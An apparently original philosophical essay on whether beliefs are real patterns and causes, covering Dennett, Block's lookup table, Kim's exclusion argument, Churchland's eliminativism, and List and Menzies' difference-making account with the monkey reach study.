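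The new frames show that we cannot infer an orderly inner process just because behaviour has an orderly pattern. Evidence about which kind of process people have comes from the experiments on visual memory and implicit attitudes, not from the frames, and Dennett's view is compatible with either result.

### The "Free Lunch" sign

Dennett holds that beliefs can be patterns and still have causal powers. In footnote 22, he responds to some readers of his draft who thought he was denying this. He argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby found a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a later difference. Experimenters can test for such a power by changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

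Dennett's example is a sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by will come to believe there is a free lunch. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the crowd less than changing what the sign means. So he thinks the intentional level is the right one for predicting and explaining what the sign does. He says philosophers who disagree have taken their idea of causation from a few examples in physics and chemistry.

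Dennett moves too quickly from prediction to causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, and records of the two together would compress well, but no one can start a storm by pushing the needle down. The experiment supports his claim better, because we can change the sign and count the customers, and the result depends on what they come to believe. This is causation as difference-making, and it may not satisfy someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect. They will say that light from the sign and neurons in the customers produced the whole effect.

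### Two sets of beliefs, equally real

Jones and Brown both saw real patterns, though they disagreed about what was noise. Dennett thinks the same could happen when two people interpret a third. Suppose they both predict what their friend Ella will do, and attribute mostly the same beliefs to her. Out of a hundred predictions, they might agree and be right 85 times, and agree and be wrong five times. They disagree on the other ten, and each is right on five of those, so each is right 90 times in total. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can improve by learning from the other. Dennett says that no deeper fact would then settle which of them had described Ella's real beliefs.

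Dennett presents this as a correction to Donald Davidson, a philosopher who also thought that what a person believes depends on how best to interpret her. Both accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that two translations of a language could fit all the evidence equally well and still differ. Davidson thought this was no more worrying than having two temperature scales, since air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius and there is no disagreement to settle. Dennett says the comparison is flawed because Jones and Brown make different predictions, possibly about something as serious as whether Ella will take her own life.

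Dennett agrees that they could often find out which of them was about to be right by studying Ella's brain just before she acts. But they would then be using the design or physical stance, and both had already accepted occasional errors to avoid that work. He argues only that such a tie is possible, and gives no real case in which two different accounts of a person remained equally accurate for years.

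If he is right, it affects what we can say about causes. Suppose Brown says that Ella ordered steak because she thought the lobster was stale, and Jones attributes her order to noise. They could test this by telling her that the lobster is fresh, but either of them could count the result among his expected errors. If there is no fact about which belief she had, there is presumably also none about which belief made her order the steak. Fodor's view doesn't have this consequence, because one of the two beliefs might match a symbol in her head and the other might not.

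Dennett doesn't think that anything goes. Richard Rorty, a philosopher who denied that theories succeed by matching reality, might have said that people only seem to predict each other well because they encourage each other to think so. Dennett replies that the same would then be true of astrologers, but no one has ever become rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them. Sailors do better off the coast of Maine with a chart of it than with a road map of Kansas, and the reason is that the chart is accurate. He thinks that everyday psychology succeeds for the same kind of reason. (Churchland expects neuroscience to replace it, but Dennett doubts that anyone would use a more accurate system that took far longer to apply.)

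### Does the pattern depend on who is looking?

Dennett himself says that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers". For example, expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance but are much worse with the same pieces placed at random, while beginners find both equally hard. Most people will see no pattern in a noisy frame if its dots are written as a string of letters and digits. *Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) objects that the concept of a pattern seems to be about what we know, and that Dennett's approach makes the reality of everyday things relative to our choice of language.

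The choice of language matters to some extent, since someone could invent one in which a single letter stands for a particular noisy frame. But a language that could name every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long on average, so this trick doesn't work for frames in general. Mathematicians have proved that changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, however long the data are. That amount could easily be larger than the 170 bits that the bar-code description saves for one small frame with 25% noise, but it is unlikely to matter when describing everything a person does in a lifetime.

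*The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) raises a different objection, using a series of noisy checkerboards much like Dennett's frames. It argues that whether the checkerboard counts as real depends on how much error we accept, so a fundamental theory, which allows no error, would not include it. The figures in the table suggest otherwise. The ideal code rebuilds the frame exactly, yet it still begins with bar code because that makes the whole description shorter. A pattern can therefore be useful even to someone who accepts no error.

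Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that a being with unlimited computing power might not need to attribute beliefs to people, and *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* discusses the reply. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered some shares. They would still have missed something if they didn't notice that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. That fact is about what would have happened if the details had been different, and it doesn't depend on anyone's limitations. Similarly, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2011) says in *Decoherence and Ontology* that it would be hard to persuade a deer that a tiger isn't objectively real, even though the tiger is a pattern in its atoms.

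An account of patterns also needs to explain why people find some of them so easily. The 2025 paper *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* connects Dennett's idea with theories on which the brain learns by building models of its surroundings, and argues that this learning consists of extracting real patterns from sensory input. If so, people divide the world into tigers, tables and beliefs partly because of how they learn, but the regularities they learn about were already there.

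### Lookup tables and marionettes

Two thought experiments describe systems that behave exactly like people but whose behaviour has the wrong kind of internal cause. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and types the next line. It could chat about peaches as well as Jennie does. Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

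Christopher Peacocke's 1983 version has a body, a marionette that looks and moves like a human but has no brain. A computer on Mars controls it by radio, using an enormous list of what a typical person would do after each possible history of experience.

We can predict both systems perfectly well from the intentional stance, so Dennett seems to have to say that they have beliefs. He has replied that no one could build them. If each speaker had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns could go in 10⁹⁰ ways, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think that anything we actually meet that talks like Jennie is not using a table. But Dennett's claim is about what it is to have a belief, and a system that no one could build can still be a counterexample to a claim like that.

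People are probably bothered by the table that controls the marionette, not by its distance from the computer on Mars. If that computer worked as a brain does, we would naturally say that someone was thinking on Mars and using a body on Earth. But a table has no single state that an engineer could change to remove the belief that there is a peach in the bowl. The engineer would have to find and rewrite a vast number of separate entries, one for each history after which the peach might matter.

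The "Free Lunch" test doesn't detect this, because a sign in a window would draw the marionette in too, and the sign's meaning would matter more than its colour. So either the marionette's belief is a cause, or experiments that change only what a system sees and hears are not enough to show that beliefs are causes. The second seems more plausible, and anyone who accepts it has to add a condition to Dennett's account about what happens inside the system.

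### Too many patterns

Another worry is that a test based on compression would count far too many patterns as real. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. We can write any set of measurements as the sum of any pattern of the same length and some noise. Scientists already find several patterns in measurements of the height of the sea. They attribute a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator to the Earth's rotation, a difference of about 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity, and a difference of about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal to causes that include tides and winds. Each pattern leaves a different amount of noise, and McAllister says that any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary.

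However, Dennett's test rules out almost every way of dividing data into pattern and noise. Suppose someone picks 900 dots at random and claims that they are the pattern in one of the frames. About half of the dots will be wrong. Describing the supposed pattern takes 900 bits and correcting it takes another 900, so the claim fails the test because the total is twice the number of bits needed to send the frame dot by dot.

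McAllister also objects that compression depends on the noise. If a real cause produces a pattern, we could rearrange the other causes to hide it, and another pattern might then compress the data better. That is true, and it happens in the frame where no one can see the squares. It shows that compression is an unreliable guide to what produced the data, but Dennett was asking whether the data contain a regularity that someone could use.

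McAllister's positive argument is that the world causes every measurement as a whole, so something must cause each part we can divide it into. This doesn't follow, because we can describe £5 in a till as £100 minus £95 even if no one ever put in £100. Dennett himself never answered these arguments. He had planned to reply to every chapter of the book that includes McAllister's, but he died before it was finished, as one of its editors recalls in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

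### Stricter tests for a real pattern

John Haugeland contrasted the frames with chess in "Pattern and Being" (1993). Anyone can tell whether a dot in the frames is black without having heard of bar code. A bottle cap can be a rook, but people can tell that it is one only by seeing how it fits into a game. Beliefs seem more like rooks than dots. Haugeland thought that observers have found a pattern of this kind only if they have standards for what its parts must do and take apparent violations seriously, rather than being able to explain away anything. If the bottle cap moves diagonally, then someone has cheated, or it wasn't a rook, or the game isn't chess.

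In 2007, James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a test for real patterns that would apply to all of science. A real pattern must support predictions about cases no one has yet observed, and it must not be redundant, since they meant to count only the patterns needed for a complete description of the world. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman describes how Dennett's idea has grown from a defence of beliefs into a general account of how things relate to their parts. If electrons are real patterns too, being a pattern doesn't make a belief less real than an electron.

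Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to exclude redundant patterns. They imagine a set of data that consists of a random 600-megabyte string written out twice. The first third of that string is a real pattern in the data, because knowing that it repeats saves 200 megabytes. Now take this 200-megabyte piece and add 200 megabytes of junk. The result tells us nothing more about the data, but it still passes, because Ladyman and Ross rule out a pattern only when a shorter one is enough to rebuild all of the data, and nothing that short could be. (McAllister has the opposite complaint, that their definition allows only one real pattern in any set of data. This example suggests that he has misread it.)

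Suñé and Martínez propose instead that a pattern is dispensable if a simpler one contains all of its information about the data. The piece with the junk is then dispensable, because the piece without the junk is simpler and just as informative. A pattern is real if it is indispensable for at least one set of data. They admit that someone could make any string count as real by inventing data in which it occurs twice, so they require the data to come from actual research.

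By their test, a complete description of Jennie's neurons doesn't make her beliefs dispensable. It would contain all the information about her behaviour that her beliefs provide, but it would be enormously longer. Her beliefs don't make the description of her neurons dispensable either, because they leave out details of her movements that it includes. Both are therefore real patterns, unless some description simpler than her beliefs captures the same information about her behaviour. This answers the objection that beliefs are redundant as descriptions, but not the objection that they are redundant as causes.

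Other proposals concern how many levels a system has. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, plot how much noise remains in some data as we allow a longer description of its regularities. Usually a few more bits of description remove only a few bits of noise, but sometimes the curve drops suddenly because a slightly longer description captures a new regularity. They take several such drops to be the mark of emergence. Jones's simple pattern and Brown's complicated one could each sit at the bottom of a drop, in which case the data, and not only the two men's tastes, would make both worth using. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, is more cautious. He argues that real patterns are only part of the explanation of how the different levels of physics fit together, and he thinks the rest lies in their mathematical structure.

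In "Really Real Patterns" (2021), Tyler Millhouse argues that the more complicated the interpretation we need to find a pattern in a system, the less real the pattern is likely to be. An observer does this interpretive work before any compression starts. The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a researcher, illustrates the problem with a well-known experiment in which scientists scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that seemed to show it considering other people's points of view.

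This helps with the chess player in the Game of Life. An observer needs a scheme for matching gliders to moves, but one short scheme works for every game. She could also claim to find a chess game in a cloud of random debris by deciding after each tick which move it stood for. But she would have to add a new entry to her scheme for every move, so the chess would come from the scheme rather than the debris.

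Millhouse's test also seems to separate Jennie from Block's machine. At any moment, the machine's state is just its place in the table, which records only what both sides have said so far. To derive beliefs from that, an interpreter would have to work out what a sensible person would believe after that conversation, which is reasoning the machine never does. If Jennie's brain keeps track of the peach in some fairly uniform way, an interpreter could get from her brain's state to her beliefs much more directly.

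## The view that the physical causes leave nothing for beliefs to do

Someone can think Jennie's beliefs are indispensable for predicting what she does and still deny that they cause any of it. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, argues that nonreductive physicalists, such as Fodor, are committed to this position. They hold that everything depends on the physical, but that believing something is not the same property as being in any physical state. Kim thinks beliefs can be causes only if believing something is the same property as being in some physical state.

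### The exclusion argument

The argument has five premises, applied here to Jennie's belief that there is a peach in the bowl:

1. Having the belief is not the same property as being in any physical state.
2. The belief supervenes on the physical, so some physical state of hers guarantees it.
3. Physics is causally closed, so a physical event with a cause at a certain time has a physical cause at that time.
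4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, like the match and the lightning that set fire to the house.
5. Beliefs and the physical states they depend on do not coincide in that way whenever someone acts.

Suppose Jennie's belief causes her to decide to take the peach. Her decision has a physical basis, which guarantees the decision whatever happened before. So Kim concludes that the belief can cause the decision only by causing its physical basis, just as the only way to cure a headache is to change something in the brain. But the belief also has a physical basis, a brain state that was sufficient for the belief and therefore for whatever the belief was sufficient for. The decision's basis therefore has two causes at once, the belief and the brain state. They are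 not independent, so by the fourth premise we must reject one of them. If we reject the brain state, closure again requires a physical cause and we face the same choice, so we have to reject the belief.

This leaves a single chain of brain states, with a belief depending on one state and a decision on a later one. Kim compares the belief and the decision to two successive shadows of a moving car. The second reliably follows the first, but the first does not cause it.

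### Ways out

| Position | Premise it gives up | What follows for Jennie's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or functional reduction | 1 | It is a brain state, and causes whatever that state causes |
| Rejecting closure | 3 | It moves her arm in a way that physics does not cover |
| Accepting two causes | 4 or 5 | It and the brain state are both sufficient for the reach |
| Epiphenomenalism | None | It exists but causes nothing |

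For beliefs, Kim himself gives up the first premise. He would define the belief by its typical causes and effects. Seeing a peach in the bowl typically causes it, and it typically causes someone who wants a peach to reach for one. He would then find what has these causes and effects in Jennie, say a certain pattern of neural activity. Her having the belief is just her having that activity, so the belief can cause everything the activity can cause. Since there is only one cause, the fourth premise no longer matters.

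Fodor's argument about bridge laws does not rule out functional reduction, because Kim thinks such laws were always the wrong test. Even someone who thought that minds and bodies change in parallel, without affecting each other, could accept them. Functional reduction can proceed one species or even one person at a time. But the belief then has no causal unity as a kind, since the states that realise it may have little in common physically. Jennie's belief is still a cause, but Fodor's general laws about believers are in doubt. Kim also doubts that functional reduction works for conscious qualities, such as how red looks, because two people's experiences of red and green could be swapped without any difference in function. He therefore claims only "something near enough" in his title.

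Epiphenomenalists accept all five premises and the conclusion. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which does nothing to drive the engine. One objection is that this view threatens knowledge gained by reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that prints syllogisms at random and, after a million invalid ones, prints a valid one with true premises. The machine doesn't know the conclusion, because the premises played no part in its printing it. If beliefs cause nothing, people who reason to a conclusion are in a similar position, including those who have worked through the arguments for epiphenomenalism. Another objection is that evolution would not have preserved beliefs if they did nothing. This objection is weaker, since useless traits can come with useful ones. Frank Jackson's example was the polar bear's coat, whose weight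 is a by-product of its warmth.

Some philosophers, including Lynne Rudder Baker, trust ordinary explanations more than closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Henry Stapp, who thinks mental states fill causal gaps in quantum physics. But rejecting closure may not be enough. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *The "Supervenience Argument"* that one version of Kim's argument doesn't need it. In that version, the belief's physical basis counts as a cause of the decision's physical basis because it is sufficient for the belief. The decision's basis then has two causes, the belief and the belief's basis, which is one too many. Someone who rejects closure but accepts supervenience still has to explain why that reasoning fails.

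Their main objection is to how Kim counts events. For him, an event is something having a property at a time, so two different properties always make two events. Davidson and many other nonreductive physicalists think that one event in Jennie's brain can be both a burst of neural activity and a belief. On their view there is only one cause, and Kim assumes from the start that this view is false. He can still ask which of the event's properties made it have its effect, as we can ask whether the soprano's note had its effect because of its pitch or its meaning. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri reply that one property excludes another only if the two are independent, and that a belief and its physical basis are not.

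Barry Loewer would accept that actions have two sufficient causes. Stephen Schiffer found it hard to believe that God was such a bad engineer, but a physicalist thinks that making the brain state is enough to make the belief, so the second cause takes no extra engineering. Kim objected in 1998 that if the brain state had been absent, the belief would have had to cause the action without any physical cause, contrary to closure. Block (2003) replies in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* with an example in which Cain strangles Abel. If the brothers had eaten different portions of the same food for the previous ten years, different molecules would have been involved in the strangling, but Cain would still have strangled Abel. In the same way, if Jennie's exact brain state had been absent, she might have had the same belief with a slightly different physical basis.

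### Why Kim needs causes to produce their effects

The fourth premise is plausible only on some views of causation. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, an event can have several causes. Jennie would not have reached without her belief, or without oxygen in the room, and neither rules out the other as a cause. Kim thinks causation is production, meaning that a cause brings its effect into being. On that view, if Jennie's brain state has already produced her reaching, nothing remains for her belief to produce.

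Kim supports this view with cases in which a cause makes no difference to whether its effect occurs. Suppose two children throw stones at a bottle, and one stone breaks it just before the other arrives. The first stone broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Kim also thinks that agency requires production. If Jennie's arm moved whenever she wanted it to, but her wanting didn't produce the movement, she might be only a spectator.

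Russo (2016), in *Kim's dilemma*, denies that mental causation is productive, because of what he calls its double-prevention structure. In double prevention, one thing stops another from preventing a third. Muscles work this way. The filaments in a resting muscle are ready to pull, but a protein covers the places where they would grip. A nerve signal releases calcium, which leads the protein to move aside. If only production counts as causation, then Jennie's neurons do not cause her arm to move either. Dualists can also appeal to double prevention. Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, holds that mental events cause nothing in the physical world but, by double prevention, enable physical events to cause others.

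Block thinks the worry comes from treating causation as work. On that picture, if the belief and the brain state each do all of the work, more work gets done than there was to do. But if causation depends on causal laws, and there are such laws at several levels, adding up the work in this way makes no sense.

There is also a tension within Kim's argument. To show that the brain state is a cause, he says that it is sufficient for the effect, or that the effect would not have occurred without it. But excluding the belief requires causation to be production, and neither of these conditions amounts to production. This supports the conclusion of *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (Raatikainen, 2018) that the argument and its premises do not fit well with any systematic view of causation.

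### Churchland's argument that there are no beliefs

In 1981 Paul Churchland argued against the existence of beliefs without relying on closure or exclusion. He claimed that everyday psychology is a theory. It consists of generalisations, such as that thirsty people tend to look for a drink, and words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from their place in it. Like any theory, it could turn out to be false. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. When they discovered the role of oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist, rather than that it was really oxygen. Churchland thinks that neuroscientists may come to the same conclusion about beliefs, a view philosophers call eliminativism.

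He points out that everyday psychology tells us little about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and people have had to stop applying it to the sea and the wind, which they once thought had moods. It also fits badly with the rest of science, while physics, chemistry and biology increasingly fit together. The complaint about sleep seems unfair, since a theory of why people act need not explain why they sleep. The poor fit with other sciences is more worrying for someone like Fodor, who expects to find beliefs in the head.

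Some critics say that eliminativism refutes itself, because Churchland presumably believes it. He replies that they are assuming the theory he rejects. By the same reasoning, someone who thought that living things needed a vital spirit could have argued that anyone who denied this must be dead.

Dennett replies, as he does about Jones's simple bets, that a more accurate theory might take too much work to use. Jennie's flatmate usually predicts her next snack correctly, and would go on talking about what Jennie wants even if neuroscientists could make slightly better predictions with a scanner and a week of computing.

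Churchland could agree and still say that there are no beliefs. Navigators find it convenient to treat the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, but there is no sphere. Similarly, people will keep using the word "belief" if a better theory is too hard to use, but that doesn't show that the word refers to anything. Neuroscientists could discover that there are no beliefs if beliefs are inner sentences, but if they are patterns of the kind Dennett describes, the flatmate's success is already good evidence that they exist.

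### Genes, hearts and the lowest level of physics

The five premises can be applied to things other than minds. What a heart does supervenes on what its molecules do, and the same is true of genes. So the argument seems to imply that hearts and genes cause nothing. It seems to imply the same even about the neurons that were supposed to exclude Jennie's belief as a cause, since they consist of molecules too.

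Block argues that if causes at one level exclude causes at the level above, all causal powers drain down to the lowest level of physics. But there may be no lowest level, since physicists have not ruled out that particles consist of smaller particles without end. In that case, the powers would never stop draining and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that no one knows whether cancer has ever killed anyone, because physicists do not know whether there is a lowest level. The lawyer is clearly wrong, and Block thinks the mistake lies in the exclusion principle.

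Kim had already replied to this kind of objection in 1998 by distinguishing levels from orders. A property's level depends on what has it, so properties of Socrates, his cells and his molecules are at different levels. Properties of different orders can belong to the same thing. Socrates's goodness, for example, supervenes on his honesty, courage and generosity, and all four are properties of Socrates. Jennie's belief and the brain state it supervenes on are likewise both properties of Jennie. So even if the exclusion argument moves causal powers from one of her properties to another, it does not move them from her to her molecules. Similarly, it leaves a heart able to pump blood, which none of its molecules can do.

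Block answers that causal powers can drain from one property to another without leaving Jennie. Her mental properties supervene on her neurological ones, those on her biochemical ones, and those on properties that physicists describe. Kim thinks the draining stops wherever two of these are the same property. If being water just is being H2O, water cannot lose its causal powers to H2O. He likewise identifies physiological properties with having certain parts in a certain arrangement.

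This works only if there is one arrangement for each property. Block gives the example of rigidity, which appears in the laws that explain why a bicycle turns when its rider leans. Diamond and glass are both rigid, but only diamond is a crystal, so rigidity is not identical with either arrangement. Kim could say that there are two properties, diamond-rigidity and glass-rigidity. He suggested something similar about pain, that a law about pain in both humans and Martians might have no more unity than "jade is green", since two different minerals are called jade. But the same law of motion holds for diamond and glass as long as they stay rigid, and Block sees no reason to replace it with two.

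If Kim can defend the causal powers of hearts and genes, the same defense works for beliefs. A particular gene has the causal powers of the DNA that makes it up, and Jennie's belief has the causal powers of her neural activity. Both cases raise the question of whether laws can cover all the different instances. This argument therefore gives a biologist who accepts that genes cause things no special reason to doubt that beliefs do too.

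### If physics has no causes

The exclusion argument assumes that physical causes exist. In *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem* (1912), Russell denied that advanced physics has any use for causes. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that had survived, like the monarchy, because people wrongly thought it harmless.

He was criticizing the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. Suppose someone puts a penny in a ticket machine. Even if the ticket should come out almost immediately, an earthquake might wreck the machine first. To guarantee the ticket, the cause has to include the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that could interfere. A cause that guarantees its effect must therefore include the state of the entire surroundings, which will probably never occur again.

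Physicists use equations that do not mark one state as the cause and another as the effect. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, relates each planet's acceleration to the positions of the other bodies. Someone who knows where everything is now and how it is moving can use the law to calculate the past as well as the future.

If there are no physical causes at the fundamental level, they cannot leave beliefs with nothing to do. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri observe that the sciences of larger things use the concept of a cause, while fundamental physics never does. They conclude that we should be more confident that beliefs cause actions than that fundamental physical properties cause anything. They add that someone could apply Kim's reasoning to physics and ask what is left for physical causes to do once the equations have fixed everything. They don't think this is a good argument, but its similarity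 to Kim's makes them doubt his.

Kim could try to restate his argument without mentioning causes. At one point he proposes a broader principle, that whatever determines an event, causally or otherwise, excludes any separate thing from determining it. The state of the world at eleven o'clock, together with the laws, determines that Jennie reaches for the peach at noon. But if the laws work equally well in both directions of time, as Newton's do, the state of the world at one o'clock determines it too. By the broader principle, that later state would compete with what happened in her brain before noon. To avoid this, Kim has to say that earlier states produce later ones and not the other way round, but Russell could not find this asymmetry in the equations.

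Russell may have been wrong to infer so much from theoretical laws. Faye (2017) argues in *Are causal laws a relic of bygone age?* that these laws are rules for describing the world, not descriptions of it. If so, the world could contain causes that the laws leave out.

Russell's view is also awkward for people who want to defend beliefs as causes, since he thought that causes in the traditional sense did not exist. He accepted only a weaker sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the second has very often followed the first, even though it may not do so next time. In this sense, wanting a peach causes people to reach for one. But a falling barometer also causes storms in this sense, so anyone who thinks that beliefs really are causes needs a notion stronger than regular sequence, though perhaps not as strong as production.

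## The view that beliefs are causes because they make the difference

On one view, a cause has to make a difference to its effect. This is a stronger requirement than regular sequence, but it doesn't require the cause to produce the effect. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave an example of how this view might support the claim that beliefs are causes. Someone has trained a pigeon to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. Did it peck because the target was red, or because it was crimson?

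Being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, and anything crimson is red. By the reasoning of Kim's exclusion argument, then, the target's redness did not cause the peck. Yet "because it was red" seems to explain the peck better than "because it was crimson", which suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. Yablo concluded that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what matters to the effect and not much else. "Crimson" is too specific, while "coloured" is too general because the pigeon ignores blue. The exact firing of Jennie's neurons may also be too specific, if a slightly different pattern would have given her the same belief and sent her to the same bowl.

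### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turn this idea into a definition. A property F makes a difference to a property G if two conditions hold:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

They apply the definition to a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures an illness at 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. All four descriptions in the table are true of the dose he took, but only the last describes what made the difference to his recovery.

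| Description of the dose | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 mg | Fails, because 100 mg does not cure | Holds |
| Exactly 150 mg | Holds | Fails, because 200 mg also cures |
| Either 100 or 150 mg | Fails, because 100 mg does not cure | Fails, because 200 mg also cures |
| At least 150 mg | Holds | Holds |

To state the first condition, List and Menzies adapt David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were the case. Lewis held that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one itself is. So to find out whether the patient would recover if he took more than 50 mg, we would look only at what actually happened. Since he took 150 mg and recovered, "more than 50 mg" would pass the condition. List and Menzies avoid this result by allowing several situations to tie as most similar, including some in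 which he takes 100 mg.

### The reaching monkeys

Their main example of a mental cause comes from research on prosthetic devices for paralysed people. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, which encodes where a monkey intends to reach but not how its arm will get there. They wrote a program that used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

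A firing rate is the number of times a neuron fires per second, and many different sequences of firing have the same rate, so the same intention can go with many exact patterns. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and does. If it reaches whenever it has that intention and never otherwise, the intention meets both conditions. The exact pattern that realised the intention meets only the first, because if that pattern had been absent, a slightly different one would presumably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the pattern did not, even though the pattern was sufficient for it.

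The experiment doesn't establish all of this. A program that is wrong about a third of the time can't show that reaching always follows intention, so List and Menzies have to idealise. The experimenters also inferred the monkeys' intentions from their movements, and did not change an intention to see what would happen. A firing rate is also as much a neural property as an exact sequence is, so Kim could agree that the rate is the cause and say that the intention is identical to the rate. To rule this out, List and Menzies would need evidence that the same intention can occur with different rates, perhaps in different monkeys.

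### Exclusion in both directions

Suppose Jennie's belief about the peach meets both conditions for making a difference to her reach. Her exact neural state then automatically meets the first, because she has the belief whenever she is in that state. It meets the second only if she would not have reached had she held the same belief with a different neural state. In that case, both the belief and the neural state made the difference. If she would still have reached, the belief made the difference and the neural state did not.

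List and Menzies prove this as a general result. A mental state and its exact neural basis both make a difference to some behaviour only if the behaviour would be absent in the closest situations where the mental state has a different basis. If the mental state makes a difference and the behaviour would still occur with a different basis, the mental state excludes its basis, which List and Menzies call downward exclusion. Kim had in mind the reverse, upward exclusion. Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* gives an example of each possibility.

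| State and effect | If a different neural pattern had realised the state | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intending to dial a number, and dialling it | The person would still have dialled | The intention only |
| Intending to dial a number, and a shaking hand | The hand would not have shaken | The intention and the pattern |
| Feeling nervous, and the strength of an electromagnetic field | The strength might have been different | The pattern only |

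A change of pattern can change the effect in both the shaking hand case and the field case, but the cases differ in how easily another pattern could have occurred. In the field case, the person could easily have felt nervous with another pattern, so feeling nervous doesn't guarantee the field and fails the first condition. In the shaking hand case, Weslake supposes that other patterns occur only in more remote situations, and the first condition ignores those situations.

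If we fixed one range of situations in advance and used it for both conditions, the case of the shaking hand could not arise. For the intention and the pattern both to be causes, the effect would have to occur in exactly the situations where the intention is present, and also in exactly those where the pattern is present. This is possible only if every situation in the range includes both or neither. So on this definition, a belief and its exact basis will rarely both be causes.

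List and Menzies say that we have to find out case by case which possibility holds, because no general principle about causation can tell us. They expect mental causes usually to exclude their neural bases, because researchers in psychology and similar sciences look for causes that work however they are physically realised. People also seem to prefer robust causes in everyday life. In one of Lewis's examples, he writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets someone a job another candidate would otherwise have had. The other candidate takes a job in a distant city, marries someone she meets there, and has descendants who eventually die. Without the letter, these descendants would never have lived or died, but it would be odd to say that the letter caused their deaths, because almost any small change along the way would have broken the chain.

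### Whether the reach still has a physical cause

If Jennie's belief excludes her neural state, it may seem that her arm moved without a physical cause. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that Menzies must therefore reject causal closure in most cases of mental causation. Kim's critics complained that he left beliefs with no causal role, and Menzies seems to leave neurons without one. He could accept this result, weaken closure, or say that mental causes do not usually exclude their neural bases. Bermúdez and Cahen find none of these options satisfactory. Menzies accepted that physical effects need not always have physical difference-makers.

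This is less radical than it sounds, because Jennie's neural state is still sufficient for her reach, so closure still holds as a claim about sufficient causes. The evidence for closure supports that claim but has no bearing on whether a sufficient cause is too detailed to make the difference. A coarser physical cause, such as a firing rate, may also make the difference. But List and Menzies must still say that a state can be causally sufficient for an effect without causing it, which is awkward. Weslake takes this as a reason to look for a different definition.

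### Which alternatives count

The second condition depends on what would have happened if the supposed cause had been absent. Weslake points out that Yablo doesn't say what colour the target would have been if it had not been crimson. Suppose the experimenter has only two cards, one crimson and one blue. Without the crimson card, the pigeon would have seen the blue one and not pecked, so being crimson now meets both conditions. Weslake thinks our judgement about why the pigeon pecked stays the same, which would be strange if that judgement depended on the other card.

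The assumption is more plausible for neurons, because small variations in firing are common, and a situation in which one neuron fires slightly later seems closer than one in which Jennie never saw the peach. But List and Menzies accept that the relevant alternatives depend on context and may differ between sciences. We can learn from research how Jennie would behave in each alternative, but not which alternatives to count.

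If we count the alternatives to a cause generously, many ordinary causal claims turn out to be false. The claim that Socrates died because he drank hemlock is false if another poison would also have killed him, since drinking hemlock then fails the second condition and only drinking poison passes. Similarly, a dog's bark did not cause the baby to wake if any loud noise would have woken it. List and Menzies could reply that without the hemlock there would have been no poison in the cup. That may be true, but then they need a reason to suppose that a pigeon not shown a crimson target would have been shown another shade of red.

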